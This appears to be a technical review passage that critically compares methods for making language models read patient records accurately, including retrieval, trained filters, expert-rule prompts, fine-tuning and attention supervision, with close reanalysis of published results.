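Reranking adds a second model that processes the question together with each passage and reorders the passages. This is more precise than comparing two separate vectors but slower, so the second model is usually applied only to the top results of a first search. In Basu's version, keyword search supplied 50 candidates and the reranker kept 20. A decisive entry ranked 51st in the keyword search would therefore not reach the reranker.

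The order of the search results matters because the software keeps only the top ones. Lopez and colleagues retrieved five chunks with a search by meaning and identified the one most similar to the text that CLEAR had retrieved. That chunk ranked about third on average when the model correctly found a condition, and fifth, or last, when it missed the condition.

### Trained filters and chunk summaries

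A hospital can also train a filter to predict which entries matter for a question. Basu's filter breaks the question and each entry into groups of three characters and uses a small neural network to score each entry for relevance. In training, an entry counted as relevant if it shared at least one word of four or more letters with a clinician's reference answer. Training takes only about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, but it teaches the filter to recognise shared vocabulary. An entry whose only link to the answer is the value "5.9" would count as irrelevant, even if the doctor had asked about potassium.

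Summarising the record in chunks avoids the need to search it. The model summarises one chunk at a time, 30 entries each in Basu's version, and then answers from the summaries. Every part of the record gets read once. However, a summary can omit a detail that seems minor within its own chunk, such as one episode of facial swelling, and the final step can't recover it. Any false statement in a summary also reaches the final step as if it came from the record. Llama 3.1 8B made 1.1 false statements per summary on discharge reports. At that rate, a record split into 20 chunks would pass about 22 false statements to the final step.

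### Testing Basu's comparison

Basu compared these methods on 83 questions about 74 patients from the MedAlign dataset. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, wrote the answers. Each search method and the trained filter supplied 20 entries, plus the five most recent ones. Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, judged whether each answer agreed with the evidence.

| What Qwen2.5-7B received | Correct, all 83 questions | Correct, 30 mid-record questions |
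|---|---|---|
| Entries chosen by the trained filter | 25.3% | 16.7% |
| Chunk summaries | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| Record compressed to about 2,000 words | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Best keyword match only | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| The sentence with the evidence, plus five recent entries | 10.8% | – |
| "Full" record | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| 20 entries from keyword search | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 20 entries from search by meaning | 2.4% | 0.0% |
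| 20 entries after reranking | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Basu concludes that matching the input to the question matters more than finding the sentence that contains the answer. The filter's lead over keyword search, 21 correct answers to 2, is too large to be chance. Its lead over chunk summaries, 21 to 12, is less certain, because a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the two were equally good. On mid-record questions, which the filter was supposed to help with, chunk summaries beat it six to five.

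The case against searching relies on a very weak definition of success. Basu counted a "hit" if any selected entry shared one word of at least four letters with the reference answer, so sharing the word "daily" was enough. Keyword search scored 98.8% by this definition, but only 45.8% when a separate model checked whether an entry supported the answer.

Basu also cut the "full" record to 16,384 tokens, removing the latest entries and leaving about a quarter of the length of the median MedAlign record. The 3.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how well Qwen2.5-7B reads a whole record.

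He also truncated the selected entries, to about 4,000 tokens. Each of his "sentences" is all the text of one event in the record, which could be an entire clinic note, so 25 of them might be much longer than the limit. Truncation may often have removed the evidence behind a "hit" before the text reached the model. If the limit applied to the whole prompt, it could even have removed the question, which came after the record.

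Something of this kind probably did go wrong. With keyword search, the model correctly answered only 2 of a group of 33 questions, many of them simple, such as "Does this patient take chronic steroids?" Guessing yes or no would probably have done better. Even when Basu gave the model the sentence with the evidence, it answered only 10.8% of all the questions correctly. Basu got similar results with the larger Qwen2.5-14B, but he cut the selected entries to the same length, so this doesn't rule out a fault in the setup.

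The filter's own score is also hard to trust. Its answers were correct 22.2% of the time when it found the evidence and 25.0% when it didn't, so finding the evidence seems to have made no difference. Basu also ran a check that hid the evidence from the judge and asked only whether each answer was specific and direct, and 14 of the filter's answers passed. The two checks disagreed on 29 answers, so only 3 of the 21 answers marked correct also passed the second check ((21 + 14 − 29) / 2). The other 18 looked evasive or off the point to the judge.

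According to Basu, this happened because the second check penalised cautious phrases such as "based on the record". Another possibility is that in many of these answers the model reported no sign of something in the record, and the reference answer happened to be negative too. A filter that removes most of the relevant text would lead the model to give many such answers.

His analysis of the failures has a similar problem. He classified 64.2% of the wrong answers after keyword search as plausible statements about the wrong item, such as the wrong test result. That would be about 52 specific-sounding answers, but the judge that wasn't given the evidence found only 5 specific answers among all 83.

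Basu also reports conflicting hit rates for the filter, 34.9% in the main comparison and between 94% and 100% in a later test of 27 variants, which included the same design. He attributes the difference to a different division of the patients and different record lengths, but he describes the division as the same in both places. This experiment is not a sound basis for a hospital to choose the filter or reject keyword search.

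### Retrieval from the patient's own notes

Lopez and colleagues provide better evidence that selecting text can help small models. They tested how well GPT-4 and five open-weight models from 2022 to 2024 could tell whether clinical notes mentioned 13 conditions and circumstances, such as depression or homelessness. The average F1 score was 0.90 when CLEAR selected the text, 0.86 when search by meaning selected it, and 0.79 when the models read the whole note. CLEAR gave the models about 1,100 tokens per note instead of the whole note's 6,100.

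Some models did at least as well with the whole note as with search by meaning. GPT-4 scored 0.90 with the whole note and 0.88 with search, and Flan-T5, an open-weight model, scored 0.88 with both. The averages favour search partly because some models had short context windows, so the researchers had to split whole notes into pieces for them. The 13 questions were also fixed in advance, which makes it easier to prepare good search terms than when doctors can ask anything.

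The study measured whether the models found the right information but didn't count hallucinations separately. Basu's judge graded answers only as right or wrong. So neither experiment can show whether retrieval from the record reduces invented statements.

Griot's *A Methodology for Developing and Integrating Large Language Models* describes another precaution that the Brussels hospital's system takes against missing facts. With every question, the system gives Qwen3-235B the patient's active allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, each with the date it was recorded. A penicillin allergy on the official list therefore always reaches the model, but one that a doctor mentioned only in a note might not. The dates help the model identify entries that may be out of date.

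The ten recent documents that the system takes from other hospitals can only be discharge letters, consultation notes or imaging reports. Griot explains that this restriction assumes a discharge letter contains everything needed to understand the patient's history. The restriction excludes a separate pathology report from another hospital, however relevant it is.

### Why missed facts are hard to notice

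If the system links each statement to its source, a doctor can check a suspected hallucination, but no link will lead the doctor to a fact the system left out. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that missed facts are the more lasting problem, because the only complete check is to read the whole record, which the system is meant to save doctors from doing. In interviews for an ongoing study, all eight clinicians raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had seriously considered missed facts until the interviewer asked about them.

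Roberts and colleagues also expect language models to improve faster than search. One of their examples is a 2020 competition to search research papers about COVID-19, in which a basic system from the 1960s won the first round. By the third round, modern methods were clearly ahead because their developers had data for tuning them. The example is stronger evidence that search methods need tuning data than that they improve slowly, and few hospitals have such data for searching their own records.

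The claim that retrieval will become the main limit is a forecast, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no large study of how much harm missed facts cause. Retrieval also isn't the only source of omissions. Asgari and colleagues examined notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of single consultations, and omissions still far outnumbered hallucinations. A hospital that monitors only the statements in its model's answers will overlook many of the errors, because it won't see which facts are missing.

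Measuring what a search misses takes human work. In competitions, organisers usually combine the top results of several search systems and have people judge them. Passages that every system missed aren't counted, so this method can make all the systems look better than they are. A hospital would probably get a more reliable measure by having clinicians read a few complete records, list the facts that a good answer needs and check how many reach the model.

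### Retrieving guidelines

Much of the published evidence on retrieval and hallucination comes from systems that search medical guidelines instead of patient records. Guidelines supply medical knowledge but no facts about the patient.

In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Llama 3.2-11B answered 100 invented questions about contrast agents, the substances that make blood vessels and organs show up better on scans. It hallucinated in 8% of answers without retrieval and in none with retrieval. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.012), though a system with a true hallucination rate of 3% would produce 100 answers without a hallucination about one time in twenty.

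Retrieval doesn't always improve accuracy. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (2026) cites a comparison of three commercial models on questions about preventive antibiotics. Retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and left the third's about the same.

Retrieval can also get worse during a conversation. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked a closed model, GPT-5 mini, the same question about medication after heart surgery 100 times, with retrieval from a European heart guideline. The hallucination rate rose from 5% at the start of a conversation to 40% after ten questions and answers. The software included the conversation in its search, so it retrieved passages related to the earlier questions.

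The 40% figure calls for caution because it comes from a single question and the judge compared each answer only with the passages retrieved for it. A true statement from the guideline would count as a hallucination if the search missed the supporting passage. Jung and colleagues suggest searching with only the latest question. This would prevent the drift, but a follow-up such as "And what dose?" means little without the question before it, so the software would first have to rewrite it as a complete question.

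### Writing clinical rules into the prompt

Another approach is to tell the model how to interpret what it reads. *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two scores that doctors use to estimate a hospital patient's risk of a dangerous blood clot. The Padua score has 11 items, such as active cancer and reduced mobility, and the study's version of the Caprini score has 38. The model decided which items applied, and an ordinary program added up the points.

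The researchers ran six open-weight models locally on Chinese records, from Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B up to DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.6. They compared three sets of instructions. The basic set gave only the task and the output format, and the second added medical definitions and worked examples. For the third, 19 specialists agreed on rules for each item and listed the phrases doctors typically use for it in records. The expert rules worked best for all six models on 50 development cases. The researchers then tested Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, on 200 cases from 20 other hospitals.

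| Instructions for Qwen3-Next | Padua accuracy | Padua F1 | Padua input tokens | Caprini accuracy | Caprini F1 | Caprini input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.91 | 0.80 | 6,829 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 8,133 |
| With definitions and examples | 0.91 | 0.78 | 7,519 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 10,366 |
| With expert rules | 0.99 | 0.96 | 11,274 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 20,187 |

General definitions and examples hardly helped with the Padua score, so the improvement must come from something more specific in the expert rules, probably the guidance on how doctors word things and what counts as sufficient evidence. The rules made the input longer, which suggests that extra text does little harm if it explains how to use the rest. Even the shortest version wouldn't have fit in the 4,000-token window of a model such as BioMistral.

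Accuracy makes the results look better than they are, because most items don't apply to most patients. A program that answered "no" to every Padua item would be right about 84% of the time. With the expert rules, Qwen3-Next missed 17 of the 341 Padua risk factors that patients had (5%) and reported 14 that they didn't have. For Caprini, it missed 67 of 730 (9%) and reported 61 that patients didn't have.

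A few errors can change a patient's treatment. Of the 17 missed Padua items, 13 were reduced mobility, which is worth three of the four points that make a patient high-risk. According to the results table, the model recognised only 89% of high-risk patients, so it classified about eight of them as low-risk. Those patients might not get treatment to prevent clots. The paper's text says instead that the model labelled eight low-risk patients high-risk, but the table and the missed mobility items both suggest that it underestimated risk.

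With the Caprini score, the model more often overestimated the risk. It correctly classified only two of the nine low-risk patients (22%). Two similar items probably contributed. The model missed 20 patients who were "currently at bed rest" and wrongly reported 20 as "confined to bed" for more than 72 hours, which is worth an extra point. Many patients may be in both groups.

Ma and colleagues read the model's written reasoning for some of the errors. When a record didn't mention whether a patient was in bed, the model inferred this from phrases such as "elevation of the affected limb". It inferred cancer from orders for tumour tests, although the rules required explicit evidence. It also treated nasal oxygen as a sign of respiratory failure. In these cases the model had the relevant text and the rules, but inferred more than the record stated.

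Of the 128 Caprini errors, 28 concerned the patient's age group. Two of the groups, as printed in the paper, overlap at age 60, which may have caused a few of these errors. Hospitals already store each patient's date of birth, so an ordinary program could fill in the age group without a language model.

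## Training the model to attend to clinical evidence

A model can misread a passage in its input, as Qwen3-Next did when it inferred cancer from an order for tumour tests. Better search can't fix such errors, but a hospital that has the model's parameters can adjust those parameters through training. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model only on correct answers, while attention supervision also rewards it for giving more attention weight to the evidence behind those answers.

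### What ordinary fine-tuning teaches

Most hospitals would fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), because training all of a model's parameters takes far more memory than running it. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to one of the model's large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 have 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many.

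The loss is usually still −ln p for each token of the correct answer, so training rewards anything that makes this answer more likely. If every training record has one of three diagnoses, and gallstones isn't among them, a model that used to answer "gallstones" can learn to stop giving that answer. This raises its score without making it any better at reading the records. It works equally well on test records with the same three diagnoses.

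The training answers can also teach a model to hallucinate. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to turn doctors' accounts of hospital stays into discharge instructions for patients. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each text found 29 hallucinations in the original model's instructions and 57 in the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning raised the fluency score from 4.05 to 4.53, but lowered the score for consistency with the source from 4.08 to 3.03.

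The whole increase came from unsupported statements, which rose from 21 to 50, while contradictions fell from 8 to 7. According to the study's annotation guidelines, the clinicians who wrote the original instructions had information that was missing from the account of the stay, which probably explains the increase. If the instructions mention a follow-up appointment that the account doesn't, the model can lower its loss on that statement only by guessing. Deleting unsupported statements from the training texts should help, but requires someone to identify them first.

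Measures of word overlap can hide this problem. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) claims that a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B minimises hallucinations in summaries of American hospital records, and supports this with overlap scores of 0.580 for single words and 0.558 for pairs of adjacent words. The score for pairs is normally much lower because pairs are harder to match. Scores this close suggest that the summaries share long identical passages with the reference texts, but they don't measure errors in the rest of the summaries.

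Medical fine-tuning may also make a model worse at using the text it receives. In *Fine-tuning medical language models for enhanced long-contextual understanding and domain expertise*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen1.5, a 2024 model, on mixtures of general and medical questions. They then gave the models Chinese medical exam questions with textbook passages that contained the answers. When the medical share of the training mixture rose from 10% to 90%, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.7%, and the other sizes lost between 3 and 5 points.

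Some of that loss may come from the scoring rule rather than from poor reading, because Yang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model explained its choice instead of giving only the letter. HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model that tends to discuss every option, scored 4.7% under this rule. They also give no score for Qwen1.5 before fine-tuning, so the results show that the mixture matters but not whether fine-tuning did any harm overall.

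### Training on better and worse summaries

Preference training uses two texts for the same input and teaches the model to make one more likely and the other less likely. Seethakantha and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B revise its own summaries after a detector flagged unsupported statements, then used each revised summary as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one. The training increased the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the model gave them before preference training.

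Hallucinations fell from 29 to 15 in the best version tested. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8, probably because of how the detector works. It compares the medical terms in the summary with those in the source, so it can flag a drug that isn't in the source, but it may miss the claim that a patient still takes a drug that doctors have stopped.

The same training reduced hallucinations from 26 to 13 in Llama-3.2-3B but only from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3 4B, according to a single clinician. The results don't include a count of omissions, but clinicians rated Llama-3.1-8B's summaries more relevant after training (3.90, up from 3.23), so that model probably didn't improve just by saying less.

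Research on general text suggests that the choice of training examples matters a great deal. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that preference training worked best with one rejected summary for each preferred one, and less well when the researchers added far more hallucinations to the rejected texts.

Developers can also train a model on summaries in which the false words are marked. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared three ways of doing this, and all three made summaries more faithful. One of the two better methods, unlikelihood training, uses the loss −ln(1 − p) for a false word, where p is the probability the model gives that word. The loss is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1. However, GPT-4o marked the false words, and the researchers leave open how reliable its marking was.

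### Adding attention to the training loss

All of these methods train only on what the model writes. In *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) also trained the attention weights, using a method they call Etiology-Aware Attention Supervision. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B and to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The models had to recognise three causes of sudden abdominal pain that doctors often confuse: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas).

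The first step was to mark the evidence. The researchers used clinical guidelines to list the examination findings, laboratory results and imaging findings that matter for each disease. Qwen2.5-32B then found these items in the patient records and put start and end markers around each, with a different pair for each kind of evidence. People checked and corrected the markings.

In the second step, the researchers chose attention heads. While the model wrote about a patient's diagnosis, they noted which input token each head weighted most at every step. A head scored a point whenever that token was inside marked evidence, and they divided each head's total by the number of marked tokens. This method resembles the test that Wu and colleagues used to find copying heads, except that the model doesn't have to copy the token. In Qwen, the highest-scoring heads were mostly the same for all three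 diseases. The researchers selected four of its 784 heads, one for examination findings, one for laboratory results and two for imaging.

The third step was LoRA fine-tuning with an extra term in the loss. For each selected head, the program calculates the share of its attention that falls on the marked evidence of its kind. The full loss is

diagnosis loss + (λ / 2) × (1 + cos(πe / E)) × (1 − average share)

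where λ sets the strength of the attention term, e is the current training step and E is the total number of steps.

Suppose a record contains the words "pancreas swollen, Tuesday", and the first two are marked as imaging evidence. Just before the model writes the diagnosis, the two imaging heads might distribute their attention like this.

| Head | pancreas | swollen | , | Tuesday | Share on evidence |
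|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The average share is 0.40, so the term in the last bracket is 0.60. If λ is 0.5, the attention term adds 0.30 to the loss at the start of training, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end, because the cosine falls from 1 to 0 to −1. The model therefore gets strong guidance on attention early and later trains almost entirely on the diagnosis.

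The diagnosis loss also differs slightly from −ln p because Li and colleagues use label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer a little below 1 to discourage overconfidence. With three possible answers, the targets might be 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to pancreatitis, the right answer, and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two, the diagnosis loss is −(0.90 ln 0.7 + 0.05 ln 0.2 + 0.05 ln 0.1), or 0.52. The full loss at the start of training is then 0.82, and the model can lower it either by raising the probability of pancreatitis or by moving attention from "Tuesday" to the swollen pancreas.

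The example uses one position in the text, while the published formula adds up attention over all positions. Tokens before the evidence can't attend to it, so evidence near the end of a record can never get a high share under that formula.

### Results on American and Chinese patients

Li and colleagues trained and tested the models on 2,143 American patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 957 had appendicitis, 648 cholecystitis and 538 pancreatitis. They kept only records with all three kinds of evidence and removed those in which the history already named one of the diseases. They split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn after training on the other four.

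Qwen reached 95.4% accuracy with the full method. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times as large and had no special training, reached about 91% overall, with 97.9% on appendicitis, 86.0% on cholecystitis and 83.4% on pancreatitis.

A harder test used 263 outpatients from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, whose first diagnosis differed from their final one. The models had trained only on the English records.

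| Accuracy on 263 Chinese cases | Untrained | Ordinary LoRA | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 67.0% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.8% | 28.1% | 42.2% |

Ordinary LoRA left both models worse than they were without training, although it had improved their accuracy on American patients. It also made their most-attended tokens less likely to belong to clinically meaningful phrases. Both results fit the idea that ordinary fine-tuning taught the models something about the American dataset instead of how to use evidence.

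The gains from the full method are less certain. Qwen got about 16 more cases right after training, but if the two results had come from separate groups of patients, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers also used the best of five training runs for each trained model. DeepSeek's score of 42.2% is only slightly higher than the 40.3% a program would get by always answering "pancreatitis", since 106 of the 263 patients had it.

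### Where the gain comes from

To find out which part of the method helps, Li and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the test on American patients.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.42% | 90.94% |
| Markers but no attention loss | 94.15% | 90.21% |
| Neither markers nor attention loss | 91.56% | 82.21% |
| Attention loss on heads not chosen by score | 73.89% | 74.15% |

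Removing the attention loss lowered Qwen's score by only 1.3 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.7. Marking the evidence in the text accounts for two thirds of Qwen's improvement over training with neither the markers nor the attention loss, and for over 90% of DeepSeek's.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the test records also contained the markers. If they did, the small models had help from Qwen2.5-32B and human reviewers during the test, and a hospital would have to mark every new record before asking for a diagnosis.

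Training the wrong heads lowered accuracy far more than training the right ones raised it. Training heads grouped by layer, instead of heads chosen by score, reduced accuracy by about 20 points for Qwen and 16 for DeepSeek compared with using no attention loss. Qwen then recognised only 31% of cholecystitis cases. Attention weights clearly affect the diagnosis, but many heads serve other functions, and forcing their attention towards the evidence probably disrupts those functions.

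The attention loss also changed which patients the models got right. Qwen's accuracy on pancreatitis rose from 84.3% to 96.7%, while its accuracy on cholecystitis fell from 94.0% to 90.1%. DeepSeek gained 15 points on pancreatitis and lost 10 on cholecystitis. Li and colleagues see the gain on pancreatitis, the rarest of the three diseases, as a sign that the models learned finer distinctions. But a model that answered "pancreatitis" more often would produce the same pattern. Answering that way would help in the Chinese test, where 40% of patients had pancreatitis, compared with 25% in the American test. The published ablation covers only American patients, so the source of the improvement on Chinese records is unknown.

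The paper reports some of these results inconsistently. Its text gives DeepSeek's accuracy on pancreatitis as 73.3%, while the table gives 84.2%. The table is probably right, because the text also reports a gain of 29.5 points over ordinary LoRA, and the version with neither markers nor attention loss scored 54.7%, which is 29.5 points below the table's figure.

That version also matches the published LoRA results elsewhere, which affects the claims about Qwen. According to the text, the full method beat LoRA by 15.7 points on cholecystitis and 23.3 on pancreatitis, but the table implies gains of only 4.9 and 10.9. The larger figures may be gains over the untrained model.

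The statistical tests don't show how large the benefit is. With five groups of patients, the smallest p-value the chosen test can produce is 1/32, or about 0.031, and this is the value reported for every significant comparison. It means that the full method did better in all five groups, but not by how much. The training rewarded attention to marked evidence, so the models' greater attention to it isn't independent support for the method. The models were tested on choosing among three diagnoses, which doesn't measure how often they would invent a finding in a summary.

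### Attention training on general text

Studies of non-medical text give attention supervision somewhat better support. *EASE-TTT* (2026) describes a method that briefly retrains the model for each question. The method selects passages that seem to contain the answer, then trains the model to shift its attention towards them when it reads the full text. This worked better than ordinary next-token training with the same passages, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing the evidence twice. In Qwen3-1.7B, training the attention of middle layers helped more than training that of the first or last layers. The drawback for a hospital is that every question would need its own training run.

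*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a method that uses a probe to identify passages that conflict with what the model has learned, then trains the model with a loss that increases attention from later tokens to those passages. This could suit atypical cases, such as a patient whose cough began before the first dose of enalapril.

Better training data can also change a model's attention without a loss term that targets attention directly. *LongCrafter* (2026) generated questions and answers from linked pieces of evidence in long texts. Models trained on this data found the needed passage almost every time, wherever it appeared in the text. The same models trained on other datasets did worse when the passage came later, with accuracy falling to about 71% for one version of Llama-3.1-8B and 40% for one of Qwen2.5-7B. The new data also increased attention to the evidence, but because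 attention and accuracy changed together, the comparison can't show that one caused the other.

*FocuSFT* argues that ordinary fine-tuning on long texts reproduces the uneven attention it should correct. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, the first five tokens of a 4,096-token sample got 30.1% of the attention, while the instructions and documents together got only 13.5%. The model therefore learns from an answer it produced while attending mostly to other tokens. On BABILong, a test that scatters facts through long stories, this training led to essentially no improvement.

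Their alternative changes training in two ways. Tokens in the source text can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the first token loses its special position. For each sample, the program trains a temporary set of LoRA matrices for two steps, updates the main parameters with these matrices in place, and then discards them. Attention to the source text rose to 41.4%, and accuracy on BABILong was 14.2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning at 4,000 tokens and 9.6 points higher at 32,000. The attention figures come from one sample under the altered training conditions. In normal use, the model again attends only to earlier tokens, and its attention may be distributed differently.

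### Rewarding a model for naming the right findings

In *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use ConCare, a small transformer trained to predict outcomes from tables of test results, to guide the training of a language model. The language model reads the same results, estimates the risk that the patient will die or return to hospital, and lists the features it rates as important. The reward compares this list with the features that ConCare weighted most. They call this expert attention guidance, with ConCare as the expert, but it doesn't train the language model's attention weights.

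The comparison score is the number of features that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. If each list has five features and they share three, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. This score makes up 40% of the reward, and the other 60% depends on the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Fang and colleagues chose this design because reading the language model's attention weights throughout training would take too much computing power. The drawback is that a model could learn to name the right features without using them in its prediction.

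Training has two stages. In the first, the program tries different series of sub-questions about each patient, such as whether there are signs of infection, and fine-tunes the model on the series with the highest rewards. In the second, the model writes eight answers for each patient, and training makes the better ones more likely.

| AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B | Death, Tongji Hospital | Death, MIMIC-IV | Readmission, MIMIC-IV |
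|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with sub-questions | 0.817 | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.812 | 0.647 | 0.519 |
| First stage only | 0.836 | 0.693 | 0.600 |
| Both stages | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.611 |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the predictions of death and made those of readmission little better than guessing. The full method did much better, but the reward for matching ConCare may not be the reason. Without that reward, the AUROC for death in MIMIC-IV fell only from 0.772 to 0.756. The test set had 200 patients, 17 of whom died, and the standard deviation of these scores is about 0.05, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Removing a different component, which allows larger updates when the model is unsure about the important features, lowered the AUROC to 0.662.

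The trained model did have one practical advantage over ConCare. When Fang and colleagues shuffled the order of the test results, ConCare's accuracy dropped sharply, but the trained model's did not. Hospitals order their data differently, so this could matter when a model is moved from one to another. The study did not test for hallucination in written notes, because the models only predicted risks from structured data.

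### Subtracting a second attention map

Another way to change attention is to redesign the operation itself. In the Differential Transformer, each head calculates two sets of attention weights and subtracts part of the second from the first:

softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ × softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)

Here the model learns λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the attention loss. Suppose the first set gives 0.4 to the evidence and 0.6 to a comma, while the second gives 0.1 and 0.9. With λ at 0.6, subtracting λ times the second set from the first leaves 0.34 on the evidence and 0.06 on the comma. Attention that both sets give to uninformative text largely cancels out.

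Basu tested this design on EHRSHOT, a set of 6,739 patient records, by predicting abnormal laboratory results.

| AUROC in Basu's test | Standard attention | With subtraction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 0.764 | 0.824 | +6.1 |
| High potassium | 0.573 | 0.615 | +4.2 |
| Low sodium | 0.750 | 0.731 | −1.9 |
| Low platelets | 0.880 | 0.865 | −1.5 |

Two tasks improved and two got worse. Basu suggests that subtraction helps when one outcome is much rarer than the other, and names anaemia and high potassium as the two most unbalanced tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, however, only high potassium is rare, at 2.4% of cases, while each of the other three results occurs in at least 28%. Rarity therefore does not explain the improvement on anaemia, the larger of the two improvements. The confidence intervals also seem to account only for the choice of test patients, although retraining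 the same small model from a different random start could change its score too.

Basu also tried using a trained filter to set the strength of the subtraction for each token based on content. This version did worse than plain subtraction on all four tasks and no better than guessing on high potassium. He found that the filter had stopped distinguishing between tokens and gave nearly all of them a value of about 0.5. Another problem is that the printed formula subtracts more attention from the tokens that the filter scores as relevant.

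These models were small classifiers, not language models. They received one ready-made vector for each of a patient's visits, so their attention weighted whole visits rather than words. A hospital also can't switch on this kind of attention in Llama or Qwen, because their parameters were trained with the standard attention formula.

### Models that read medical images

Attention training is easier for images, because another image model can identify the relevant regions. In *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation*, Chang, Wang and Ma (2026) used UniMed-CLIP, a model trained on medical images and their descriptions, to train LLaVA-Med-1.5 and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Their method, MEDALIGN, is unrelated to the Stanford dataset of the same name. It changes the model during training and needs no intervention afterwards, whereas Attention Imbalance Rectification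 changes attention weights while the model generates text.

One added loss measures how much the model's attention over the image differs from the teacher's. Another trains the model to represent parts of the image, such as two patches of the same liver, as similar when the teacher does. On open questions from SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med's score rose from 83.3% with LoRA alone to 84.9% with both losses. On VQA-RAD it rose from 37.0% to 39.6%, while HuatuoGPT-Vision's score stayed at 43.8%.

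Each loss helped on its own, and the two together helped most. Training an early layer lowered the score, and training a middle layer worked best, as in *EASE-TTT*. Chang and colleagues present the method as a remedy for hallucination, but they mainly measure how often answers are correct and how closely generated reports match those by radiologists. They also show individual cases in which a hallucination disappeared, such as a brain scan where LoRA alone had added a tumour to the correct diagnosis of swelling.

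## Checking answers before they are used

Neither better search nor better training removes every error, so a hospital also needs ways to catch wrong answers before anyone acts on them. The checks that need the least computing power and staff time rely on the model that wrote the answer and may repeat its mistakes. Comparing the answer with the patient record or having a doctor review it is a more independent check, but takes more computing power or staff time.

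### Asking for the evidence first

The simplest precaution is to change the prompt. Liao and colleagues tried several prompts on the 962 EHRNoteQA questions. One asked for the evidence before the answer, and another for the answer before an explanation. Others added an example from the patient with the most similar discharge summary. The example showed a good answer, a mistake with its correction, or both.

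| Answers that GPT-4o accepted | BioMistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B (distilled) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.8% | 76.9% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| Evidence first | 52.9% | 76.3% | 86.5% | 87.7% | 93.7% |
| Answer first, then explanation | 52.7% | 78.3% | 89.1% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Good example | 52.2% | 74.8% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Mistake with correction | 49.7% | 75.9% | 89.0% | 86.9% | 92.0% |
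| Both examples | 48.4% | 74.7% | 89.0% | 86.9% | 93.0% |
| Self-critique with an example | 50.8% | 81.9% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 93.4% |

Asking for evidence first raised Qwen3-8B's score but lowered those of the other four models. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that chains of thought helped with medical reasoning. Asking for evidence can't help if the model picks the wrong evidence, such as an outdated medication entry.

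DeepSeek and Qwen3 did surprisingly better when told to give the answer first. Both can reason at length before they begin the visible response, so the instruction may have changed only the order of what appeared there.

The permitted length of a model's explanation can also affect its accuracy. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four local models judged the urgency of patients' need for care, using 78 short case descriptions and a four-level scale. Cutting the permitted explanation from 150 words to two or three sentences raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59.0% to 74.4% but lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's from 50.0% to 29.5%. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B lost 3.9 and 2.6 percentage points. The paper suggests that DeepSeek needs a longer explanation to reason well, while Mistral's longer explanations only add noise.

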